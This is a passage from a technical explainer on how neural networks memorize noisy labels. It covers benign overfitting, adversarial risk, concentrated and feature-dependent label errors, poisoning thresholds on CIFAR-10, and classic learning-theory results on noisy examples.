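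This result is consistent with the tolerance of random errors, because the wrong answers were the same model's own mistakes rather than random errors, so the verifier rewarded it for errors it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang also tried random answer keys, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. A random key almost never matches any answer, so neither correct nor wrong answers get a reward, and J is close to zero.

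Their more important objection is that real verifiers and answer keys don't make mistakes at random. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

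## What does memorizing wrong labels do to the rest of the network?

A network that memorizes wrong labels assigned uniformly at random can keep most of its clean test accuracy, because it can fit each one using details of the input that few others share. Memorizing them still moves the decision boundary closer to correctly classified inputs, so a smaller change to an image is enough to alter its predicted class. Clean test accuracy doesn't measure this loss of robustness.

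### Hiding errors in unimportant directions

A linear model shows how a classifier can reproduce wrong labels and still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the smallest-weight solution that fits every label, which is the one gradient descent reaches when the weights start at zero. The paper proves that this solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule if a few directions in the data matter for prediction and a great many others vary only slightly. The model can fit the label errors using those many unimportant directions, where they have little effect on its predictions.

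Take 100 training examples with labels +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", 20 of them wrong. Each input has one informative coordinate, which equals its true class, and $p$ coordinates of Gaussian noise whose variances are equal and add up to 20. The noise coordinates reveal nothing about the class, but they differ from one example to the next, like the backgrounds of photographs. When $p$ is large, the noise parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the weight on the informative coordinate comes to

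$$w_1\approx\frac{n(1-2\varepsilon)}{n+20}=\frac{60}{120}=0.5.$$

The noise coordinates make up the difference between the informative coordinate's contribution and the label. A correctly labeled cat gets 0.5 from the informative coordinate, so its noise coordinates must add another 0.5 to reach its label of +1. A cat labeled "dog" also gets 0.5 from the informative coordinate, so its noise coordinates must contribute −1.5 to reach −1.

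A new cat gets the same 0.5, plus a random amount because its noise coordinates overlap slightly with those of the training examples. The variance of this random amount is about $0.65\,n/(p-n)$, where 0.65 is the noise coordinates' average squared contribution on the training examples. The table gives the results.

| Noise coordinates ($p$) | Weight on the informative coordinate | Standard deviation of the random amount | Test error |
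|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 | Practically zero |

All three classifiers reproduce all 100 labels, including the 20 wrong ones. Overfitting is seriously harmful in the first row, slightly harmful in the second and benign in the last.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers squared error and unequal variances. Sort the variances from largest to smallest as $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and set aside the $k$ largest, choosing the smallest $k$ for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. The effective number of remaining directions is

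$$R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ is small compared with $n$, fitting the noise adds about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\right)$$

to the expected squared error, up to constant factors, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With 10,000 equal noise coordinates, $k=1$ and $R_k=10{,}000$, so the added error is about $0.02\,\sigma^2$. A matching lower bound shows that the cost is real. With as many equally important directions as examples, for instance, it stays above a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$ however much data there is.

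The total variance must also be small compared with $n$, or the unimportant directions absorb the true pattern along with the errors. If the noise variances in the example added up to 900 instead of 20, the informative weight would be only 0.06. Meeting one of these two requirements makes the other harder to meet. For data with infinitely many directions and fixed variances that shrink like a power of $k$, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink at almost exactly the rate $1/k$. When the data have a large but finite number of dimensions, overfitting can be benign for many more patterns of variance.

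The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and Bartlett and colleagues call extending it to them an important open problem. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the answer can be very different for non-Gaussian data. The errors also have to be patternless, because an interpolating model repeats patterned errors on new inputs.

### Where a deep network stores the errors

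A deep network could confine its errors to a few layers and keep the others useful. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, found something close to this when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The network had an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a small MLP, which turns the features into a class.

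To test the features, they classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features. The vote used the correct labels, so it shows whether the encoder places images of the same class close together, regardless of what the last layers do.

| Training | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None (starting weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with data augmentation | 76.2% |
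| Correct labels | 83.6% |
| Correct labels, with data augmentation | 91.3% |

Without augmentation, an encoder trained to memorize random labels lost even the modest usefulness it had before training. With augmentation (random crops, flips, color changes and blends of two images), the encoder learned good features even though the full network still fit every random label. The random labels had almost no effect on the encoder's features. Those labels could be decoded only in the final MLP, where accuracy on the true classes fell to chance.

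The network learned nothing about animals or vehicles from the random labels themselves. The useful information came from augmentation, which gives many versions of one photograph the same label. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that there are too many versions to memorize separately, so the network has to represent them similarly. When they gave each version its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of versions grew, until the network couldn't fit them in 5,000 epochs.

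The distance between the features of two versions of an image, divided by the distance between the features of different images, was 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. With augmentation, it was 0.68, almost the same as for correct labels with augmentation (0.69).

Giving one random label to several images of the same class isn't enough, because the images also have to look alike. In another run, Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 images and replaced the altered versions of each with other photographs of its class. The vote then reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images.

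Networks trained on random labels learn something useful even without augmentation, but mainly in their early layers. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labeled images and then retrained them on different images. Retraining was usually faster than training from scratch, whether the new labels were correct or random. They rescaled the weights between rounds to rule out larger weights as the sole explanation for the speedup.

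This happens because the first layer adapts to the images. Small patches of photographs vary more in some directions than in others. For example, overall brightness varies a lot, while fine checkerboard patterns vary very little. Maennel and colleagues prove for Gaussian inputs that training on random labels lines up the first layer's weights, on average, with these directions of variation. The proof uses symmetry, since neither the random labels nor the starting weights favor any direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs.

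In a small convolutional network, replacing the trained first-layer filters with random ones that had the same pattern of variation reproduced almost all of the gain in training speed. The gain therefore didn't depend on anything the filters had memorized about individual images.

In some settings, pretraining on random labels slowed later training on new images. Many units in the network's last layers had become so specialized for the first set of images that they stopped responding when training moved to the second. Widening the network reduced the problem. In the example that Maennel and colleagues show in detail, pretraining on random labels lowered final test accuracy on correct labels, whether or not it sped up training.

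### Memorization across many layers

Replacing a late layer may not remove memorized errors when only some labels are wrong, although the results above might suggest it would. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks with uniform errors in 10% of the labels, then reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its starting weights and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again reproduced nearly all the wrong labels, which the retrained layer had never seen. The other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

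The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. The nearest-neighbor vote shows where in the network the random labels can be recovered, while resetting a layer shows whether the network needs what that layer stored. A final layer can give a particular photograph a wrong label only if earlier layers pass on enough detail to distinguish it from similar ones. Also, one network was trained with no correct labels, while the other was trained with 90% correct labels.

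A small number of units is responsible for each memorized wrong label. For each image, Maini and colleagues switched off convolutional channels one at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered most for that image, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. In both cases, the channels were scattered over many layers.

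Storage of this kind is less separate than in the linear example. While the ResNet-9 was fitting its wrong labels, the gradients from correct and wrong labels pointed in largely opposite directions in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of that period. If the two kinds of label had changed different weights, the similarity would have been near zero.

To estimate how much memorization lowers accuracy, Maini and colleagues gave each training image a small set of units that were active only when that image was in the batch. After training, they switched these units off.

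| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, units on | Wrong labels reproduced, units off | Clean test accuracy, units on | Clean test accuracy, units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Memorization therefore lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on the two datasets of digits. These figures apply to networks built to keep memorization in separate units, and an ordinary network might lose more or less. Switching those units off also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's correctly labeled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images that the network then got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, so the units had stored rare, correctly labeled examples as well as wrong labels.

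Where memorization shows up also depends on the type of network and how it is trained. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, tracked how each layer's features changed over 4,000 epochs. In a vision transformer, the layers changed together as the network moved from learning general features to memorizing. In a ResNet-18, only some layers showed a clear transition. The transition was sharper with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

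### Stored errors bring the decision boundary closer

In the linear example, wrong labels also make predictions easier to flip with a small change to the input, which test accuracy does not measure. With 10,000 noise coordinates, the model classifies new inputs almost perfectly. The smallest change that flips a prediction moves the input along the weight vector, by a distance equal to the size of the prediction divided by the length of that vector. With 20% wrong labels, the prediction is about 0.5 and the length 1.88, so the distance is 0.27. With all labels correct, it would be 0.91, so the wrong labels reduce it by more than two thirds. Both distances are fairly small compared with the length of a typical input, which is 4.6.

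Adversarial risk measures this weakness. For a classifier $f$, a true labeling rule $f^*$ and a largest allowed change $\rho$, it is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f)=\Pr_x\big[\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \lVert z-x\rVert\le\rho \text{ and } f(z)\ne f^*(x)\big].$$

At $\rho=0$ this is the ordinary error rate. In the linear example at $\rho=0.3$, it is about 78% after training with the wrong labels and practically zero after training with correct ones, although both models have nearly perfect clean test accuracy.

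*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct way for memorized errors to raise adversarial risk. If a network has memorized a cat picture as "dog", it answers "dog" for at least one point among the cats. Anyone who can alter a nearby cat picture to match that point can get the wrong answer. An earlier paper, *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), argued that with any amount of label noise and unlimited data, a classifier that fits every training label has misclassified points arbitrarily close to every input.

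Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified version of MNIST. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the images were too similar for the network to memorize the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With the strongest pixel noise, the network fit every label, and for a range of label noise rates its test error stayed very close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

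On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as the share of randomized labels increased. In the simplified version, most successful attacks ended up close to mislabeled training images in the network's internal features. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the true pattern but not the wrong labels, so early stopping can also protect against small changes to the input.

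Adversarial training makes some errors harder to memorize. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fit the entire training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 images, 994 of which had been randomized. About 8,100 labels should have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still memorized about seven in eight of them. Adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit rare, correctly labeled images, which lowers clean test accuracy.

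These findings contradict *Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, which states that the risk of adversarial attacks is "not obviously related" to memorization. However, Sanyal and colleagues stress that networks trained on clean labels are also vulnerable to these attacks, partly because standard training favors simple boundaries that pass close to the data.

### A guarantee for every interpolating classifier

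Sanyal and colleagues also proved a theorem, but it requires the data to form dense clusters that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that requirement. Choose any bounded (strictly, compact) region $C$ of the input space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the probability that an input falls in it. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region. For two classes and uniform noise at rate $\varepsilon$, if the number of training examples satisfies

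$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,\mu(C).$$

With enough noisy data, any interpolating classifier is open to attack on at least a quarter of the inputs in the region, however it was trained. If 100 balls cover all the data, 10% of the labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, about 66,000 examples are enough.

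Paleka and Sanyal's proof covers the region with balls of radius $\rho/2$. One of the two classes accounts for at least half the probability in the region. They discard the balls that contain too little of this class, and the rest still cover at least half of it. With $n$ examples, each remaining ball almost certainly contains at least one mislabeled example. Two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so every input of that class in the ball is within $\rho$ of a point that the classifier gets wrong. These inputs make up at least half of a class that has at least half the region's probability, which gives the factor of a quarter.

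For real images, the theorem requires impossibly large datasets. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering all possible images would require at least $10^{784}$ training examples. Counting the balls exactly gives $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$. Yet Sanyal and colleagues saw the effect with the ordinary MNIST training set.

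The gap between the theorem and the experiments remains even after accounting for the fact that real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images. If real images lay on a surface with $k$ dimensions, the required number of examples would grow in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon\rho^k)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of noisy labels and $\rho$ is the size of the adversarial change. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial error reached 80% with 10% label noise and changes of 0.004, and also with 70% label noise and changes of 0.001. The theorem can explain both results only if $4^k=7$, which makes $k$ about 1.4, far below the number of ways in which photographs vary.

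A better proof of the same kind can't remove the problem either, because Paleka and Sanyal construct data on a sphere for which some classifier fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with almost no adversarial risk. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabeled points. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion examples.

The vulnerability of real networks must therefore come largely from the way they fit errors. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the region where a network's prediction changes may be narrow among the real data but much wider just outside them. A small change that makes an image slightly unrealistic could then produce a wrong prediction even if no mislabeled image is nearby. They saw this pattern in small networks trained on 50 points with 10% wrong labels. The linear example is similar: its training inputs are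 typically more than six units apart, but a change of 0.27 is enough to alter a prediction. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable with far fewer examples than the general theorem requires, but they haven't proved it.

### Uniform errors compared with worst-case poisoning

Paleka and Sanyal use the same counting method to compare uniform errors with an attacker's. Their poisoner adds $\varepsilon m$ wrongly labeled inputs of its choice to a dataset of size $m$, and places them so that as many other inputs as possible are within distance $\rho$ of one. Uniform errors strike at the same rate $\varepsilon$ in a dataset of size $T$. If $T$ is at least of the order of $m\log m$ and the poisoner puts a substantial share of inputs at risk, then with high probability

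$$R^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,R^{\text{poisoner}}_{\rho}.$$

Uniformly random label errors guarantee at least half the adversarial risk that the worst-case poisoner can guarantee, given twice the allowed change to each input and a logarithmic factor more data. Random errors sometimes land close together, so it takes more data for them to reach every area the poisoner would have chosen. Once an error lands anywhere in such an area, doubling the allowed change brings the rest of that area within reach.

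The logarithmic factor can be large in practice, so uniform errors at the same rate as a poisoner's may need many more wrong labels to have a comparable effect. Suppose a poisoner puts half of all inputs at risk by placing 1,500 wrong labels in a dataset of 50,000, a rate of 3%. With uniform errors at that rate, Paleka and Sanyal's formula requires about 2.1 million examples for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. That is 41 times as much data, containing about 62,000 wrong labels.

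The comparison also concerns the risk that every interpolating classifier must have, including one that confines each error to the smallest possible region. The formal version counts only inputs near a wrongly labeled point. A real attacker only needs to affect the network that training produces, and may want to make it fail on one class or change its answer for one image without altering any test input. The theorem doesn't compare how much chosen flips and uniform errors lower clean test accuracy, so it gives no reason to expect that a network that stays accurate under uniform errors will also stay accurate under the same number of chosen ones.

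### Human errors carry less adversarial risk

Human labeling errors increased adversarial risk less than uniformly random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 until they fit every label. They used the majority-vote human labels collected by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, about 9% of which are wrong. Networks trained on these labels were almost as hard to fool with adversarial examples as those trained on the original labels, while networks trained with the same rate of uniform errors were clearly easier to fool. Uniform errors also did more harm on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong.

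Randomly placed label errors do more harm than human errors when test images are deliberately altered, but Wei, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy on ordinary test images.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the lower adversarial risk to people mislabeling images that were more unusual than average. They judged how unusual an image was by how much worse a network did on it when it was left out of training. Few other images lie near an unusual one, so a wrong answer there puts few inputs at risk.

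They prove that this can happen for data where half the inputs form a few dense clusters and the other half are spread over many sparse ones. Uniform errors soon reach every dense cluster, and every interpolating classifier is then vulnerable. If the same number of errors fall only in the sparse clusters, some classifier can fit them all with very little adversarial risk.

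## What changes when the wrong labels are concentrated?

When errors are concentrated, a wrong label can become as common as the correct one at a much lower noise rate. With ten classes, uniform noise has to reach 90% for this to happen, because the errors are split among nine wrong labels. If all the errors in a class carry the same wrong label, 50% is enough. If they also fall on one recognizable group of images, mislabeling half of that group is enough, which can be a fraction of a percent of the dataset. A network that fits every training label may repeat patterned errors on new images even while the correct label still has a majority.

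### Errors that go to only a few classes

Suppose a fraction ε of the cats in a dataset have wrong labels, and these errors divide evenly among $s$ other classes. Among cats, the label "cat" has a share of $1-\varepsilon$, and each of the $s$ wrong labels has a share of $\varepsilon/s$. The shares are equal when

$$1-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

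Oyen and colleagues derive this tipping point for class-dependent noise. It is 50% for $s=1$, 67% for $s=2$ and 83% for $s=5$. The total number of classes doesn't appear in the formula, so ImageNet's thousand classes give no protection if every mislabeled terrier is labeled as the same other breed. Uniform noise is the special case in which $s$ is one less than the number of classes.

When some wrong labels are more common than others, the tipping point depends on the most common one. If that label accounts for a share $q$ of the errors, the tipping point is $1/(1+q)$.

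The formula assumes that the image clearly belongs to its class, or that similar classes lose labels to each other at the same rate. For an ambiguous image, the most likely label can change at a much lower noise rate. Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, and annotators label a fraction ε of cats "dog" but never mislabel dogs. The label "dog" becomes more likely than "cat" when $0.4+0.6\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.6(1-\varepsilon)$, which happens once ε passes about 17%.

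In experiments on artificial data, Oyen and colleagues found that the point at which a small network's accuracy collapsed depended on $s$ and not directly on the number of classes. They then trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. They flipped labels to the $s$ classes that looked most similar according to a fixed image fingerprint, which gives similar pictures similar codes. The table shows clean test accuracy with one of the methods, MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

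| Wrong classes receiving the flips ($s$) | Tipping point | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.62% | 77.77% | 12.27% | 5.16% |
| 2 | 67% | 90.45% | 86.33% | 64.29% | 4.59% |
| 5 | 83% | 90.69% | 85.01% | 76.02% | 28.16% |

At ε = 0.2, the number of wrong classes made almost no difference to accuracy. With $s=1$, accuracy fell by 65 points between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.6, which lie on either side of the tipping point. The lowest accuracies were below the 10% expected from guessing because the network had learned to give most images a particular wrong label.

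Accuracy can also collapse before the tipping point. With $s=5$ and ε = 0.8, the examples of each class still have about 1,000 correct labels, compared with 800 for each wrong class that receives flips. An ideal classifier with enough data would answer correctly, but the network reached only 28% accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the image

A class can have mostly correct labels while some kinds of image within it, like the blurred cats earlier, do not. Among images that look like a particular input $x$, let $k$ be the most likely true class and $j$ the runner-up, with probabilities $m^*_k$ and $m^*_j$. If noise changes a fraction $p$ of the true $k$ labels to $j$, the label probabilities become

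$$m_k=(1-p)\,m^*_k,\qquad m_j=m^*_j+p\,m^*_k.$$

The Bayes classifier switches to $j$ once the flipped share $p\,m^*_k$ exceeds half the original lead, $(m^*_k-m^*_j)/2$.

Oyen and colleagues use these equations to describe the worst kind of noise, which always changes the label to the runner-up and falls mainly on inputs with the highest ratio $m^*_k/m^*_j$. These inputs are the clearest examples of a class, far from the boundary with any other.

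Each flipped label lowers accuracy more among clear images than among ambiguous ones. Predictions on ambiguous images are easier to change, but there is less accuracy to lose. Suppose that among 100 similar images, 55 are cats and 45 are dogs. Flipping the labels of all 55 cats makes the classifier predict "dog", and its score falls from 55 correct to 45. If 99 of the images are cats and one is a dog, flipping all the cat labels lowers the score from 99 to 1. The number of correct predictions lost per flipped label is about 0.18 in the first group and 0.99 in the second.

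An attacker who wanted to use fewer flips would flip only enough labels to pass the tie, just over 5 in the first group and just over 49 in the second. In both groups, the Bayes classifier would lose about two correct answers per flip. Clear examples are therefore the better target for noise that flips every example it reaches, but not necessarily for an attacker who can choose how many labels to flip in each group.

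On artificial two-dimensional data, this worst-case noise significantly lowered a small network's accuracy at ε = 10% and 20%, far below the tipping points for uniform and class-dependent noise. Oyen and colleagues also tested noise that was equally likely to mislabel any example, with only the choice of wrong label depending on the input. Its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of class-dependent noise. The damage therefore came mainly from which examples were mislabeled.

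Two standard remedies, CleanLab (which removes examples that are probably mislabeled) and co-teaching, raised accuracy at ε = 10%. At higher rates, CleanLab had little effect and co-teaching did worse than ordinary training. In five dimensions, the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew, so the effect may be a different size on other data.

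The CIFAR-10 experiments don't test the worst case. There, Oyen and colleagues chose feature-dependent flips by comparing each image's fingerprint with the average fingerprints of other classes, not by finding the clearest examples. The results were mixed:

- At ε = 0.2, feature-dependent and class-dependent noise gave accuracies within two points of each other for all four methods in the main comparison.
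- At ε = 0.4 and $s=2$, feature-dependent noise was worse for MixUp, which reached 78.30% instead of 86.33%.
- At ε = 0.6 and $s=1$, feature-dependent noise was milder for all four methods. MixUp reached 41.75%, compared with 12.27% under class-dependent noise.

A likely reason for the last result is that class-dependent noise above its tipping point makes the network learn the wrong label for a whole class, while feature-dependent noise at the same rate leaves some kinds of image with mostly correct labels. Dependence on the input is harmful only when it concentrates enough errors on similar images that wrong labels outnumber correct ones where they otherwise would not.

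### Counting flips on CIFAR-10

Uniform noise at ε = 0.8 leaves 1,000 of the 5,000 labels in each CIFAR-10 class correct and divides the other 4,000 among nine wrong classes, about 444 each. The correct label is still more than twice as common as any wrong label, although 40,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong.

An attacker who changes "cat" to "dog" on 2,501 cat images leaves 2,499 with the correct label, so most cat images are now labeled "dog" although only 5% of all labels have changed. In a subgroup of 200 images, such as black cats, changing 101 labels, or 0.2% of the total, is enough to make most of the labels wrong. Uniform noise at either rate would barely change these counts.

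Random noise makes the attack cheaper by using up the correct label's lead. With 1,000 "cat" labels and 444 "dog" labels, the lead is 556. Changing one "cat" to "dog" takes a label from one side and gives it to the other, so each flip reduces the lead by two, and about 279 flips reverse it. In general, uniform noise on a class of $n$ images with $c$ possible labels leaves a lead of

$$n\left(1-\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c-1}\right),$$

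and the attacker needs just over half that number.

| Uniform noise already present | Correct labels on cats | Labels for each wrong class | Chosen flips needed | Share of all 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 2,501 | 5.0% |
| ε = 0.2 | 4,000 | 111 | 1,945 | 3.9% |
| ε = 0.4 | 3,000 | 222 | 1,390 | 2.8% |
| ε = 0.6 | 2,000 | 333 | 834 | 1.7% |
| ε = 0.8 | 1,000 | 444 | 279 | 0.6% |

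These are expected counts, and chance shifts the last one by roughly 20 flips either way. In the subgroup of 200 cats at ε = 0.8, about 40 labels are correct and each wrong class has about 18, so a dozen chosen flips would typically be enough to make one wrong class the most common label.

A network can therefore score well on data with 80% uniform noise and still have very little margin left, since its accuracy shows that the correct label is ahead but not by how much.

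Adding random labels has a different effect from replacing correct ones. At a dilution ratio of α = 10, the cats have about 10,000 correct labels and 5,000 for each wrong class. The correct label still leads by 5,000, so the attacker still needs 2,501 flips, but those are now only 0.45% of the 550,000 labels. The dilution therefore doesn't help an attacker who can change a fixed number of labels, but one who can change a fixed percentage can now flip eleven times as many.

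These counts are for the Bayes classifier, and it may take more or fewer flips to change a network's predictions. The 200 black cats share ears and whiskers with 4,800 other cats, and a network that hasn't learned to separate the two groups may keep classifying them all as cats. But a network trained until it fits every label may start making mistakes long before the wrong label has a majority.

### Networks that repeat errors below the tipping point

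Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed this on a version of CIFAR-10 with only two labels, "animal" and "object". They relabeled each cat as "object" with probability 30%, which made 3% of all labels wrong, and trained a WideResNet (a residual network with wide layers) until it fit the whole training set. On test images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected.

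A Bayes classifier would have made none of these errors, because 70% of the cats still had the correct label. The network also confined the errors to cats, even though the only labels it learned from were "animal" and "object".

Another experiment used the ten original classes and relabeled one class as another with probability $p$, for values of $p$ from 0 to 1. The Bayes classifier's error on that class would jump from zero to 100% at $p=0.5$, but the network's error rose almost in proportion to $p$.

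An attacker can do partial damage to one class with fewer flips against an interpolating network than against the Bayes classifier, but needs more flips to make the network fail on the whole class. If the network followed the pattern exactly, 1,500 flips among 5,000 cats would make it misclassify 30% of new cats, while the Bayes classifier would misclassify none. At 2,501 flips, the Bayes classifier would misclassify every new cat, and the network about half.

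The pattern also appeared when every class had errors. Nakkiran and Bansal kept each label with probability 50%, changed it to one wrong class with probability 30%, and changed it to another with probability 20%. The most common wrong label accounts for 60% of these errors, so the tipping point is 62.5% wrong labels, and the Bayes classifier would still be right at 50%. But the network's errors on test images had nearly the same distribution as the errors in the training labels.

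They propose a general rule for interpolating classifiers. Let $L(x)$ be the group an input belongs to, $y$ its label under the noisy labeling, and $f(x)$ the network's answer. Then for new inputs,

$$\big(L(x),f(x)\big)\approx\big(L(x),y\big).$$

Within each group, the network gives each wrong answer about as often as that wrong label appeared there in training. The rule applies only to groups that the network could learn to recognize. To check whether it could, one trains the same type of network on the same number of examples, with the groups as labels, and measures whether it can predict the group of a new input.

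The simplest case is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If a new cat's nearest neighbor is nearly always a cat, and 30% of the training cats have the label "object", then about 30% of new cats get that label. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the rule for this classifier, assuming that the nearest neighbors of random test points are distributed almost like random test points. The rule remains a conjecture for deep networks.

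The conjecture has known exceptions. A multilayer perceptron didn't confine its errors to cats, because it couldn't tell cats from dogs well enough even when trained on correct labels. A ResNet stopped early didn't show the 30% effect, because it hadn't fit the wrong labels. Groups of independently trained networks that vote on the answer also behaved more like the Bayes classifier. If each network labels a given cat an object 30% of the time, and their mistakes are not strongly correlated, most of them will usually label it an animal. Voting helps only below the tipping point, because above it most of the networks will be wrong.

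The conjecture also covers uniform noise, yet interpolating networks don't always repeat uniform errors at the training rate. In Maini and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a network that fit 10% uniform label errors misclassified only 1% of test images. Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they haven't established which networks and datasets follow the rule. Their experiments are strong evidence that damage can occur below the tipping point, but they don't show that it always does.

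### Random errors average out, but concentrated ones need not

Learning theory also distinguishes random errors from chosen ones. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studied uniform noise in two-class problems. The learner has $N$ candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $d$ of inputs. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

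$$d(1-\varepsilon)+(1-d)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+d(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The correct rule has $d=0$ and disagrees with a fraction ε of the labels. Every rule with an error above some tolerance γ disagrees with at least $\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$ more. When ε is below one half this gap is positive, and with enough data chance can no longer hide it. A sufficient number of examples is

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

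where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million candidate rules, a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 88,000 examples at ε = 30% and 1.4 million at ε = 45%. More noise makes learning more expensive, but it doesn't limit the accuracy that the learner can eventually reach. (Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still be computationally infeasible, even for simple kinds of rule.)

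The argument requires the same noise rate for every input. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what happens otherwise. There are two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which occur 10% and 90% of the time, and the correct label for both is "positive". Labels are wrong 60% of the time for $a$ and 48% of the time for $b$, or 49.2% on average. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that calls $a$ negative disagrees with only

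$$0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.48=47.2\%.$$

The wrong rule wins although the average noise rate is below one half, and more data only makes its victory more certain.

An attacker can exploit this with far fewer errors. Suppose the attacker can make a fraction ε of the labels wrong, and let $R$ be a region that contains a fraction 2ε of all inputs. Two possible rules, $f_0$ and $f_1$, give opposite answers in $R$ and the same answers everywhere else. The attacker replaces each label in $R$ with a coin toss. On average, half the tosses give the right label, so a fraction ε of all labels become wrong.

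The training data now look the same whether $f_0$ or $f_1$ is the truth. For any input in $R$, whatever the learner's classifier $h$ answers is wrong under one of the two rules, so

$$\mathrm{error}(h,f_0)+\mathrm{error}(h,f_1)\ge 2\varepsilon.$$

The average of the two errors is at least ε. Since the learner cannot use the data to adapt $h$ to the true rule, its expected error must be at least ε in one of the two cases. The proof doesn't depend on the number of examples, so this bound holds however much data the learner has.

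These labels are random, but uniform noise at the same rate would be harmless with enough data, so concentrating them in one region causes the damage. With ε = 5%, the region can hold 10% of the inputs, as much as a CIFAR-10 class. This is why the earlier count also gave a threshold of 5% of all labels.

The damage to average error has an upper limit too, if the learner chooses from a set of rules with limited flexibility. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the training labels. The learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, which also disagrees with at most ε of them, so the two rules differ on at most 2ε of the training inputs. With enough data, the learner's error on new inputs is at most slightly above 2ε.

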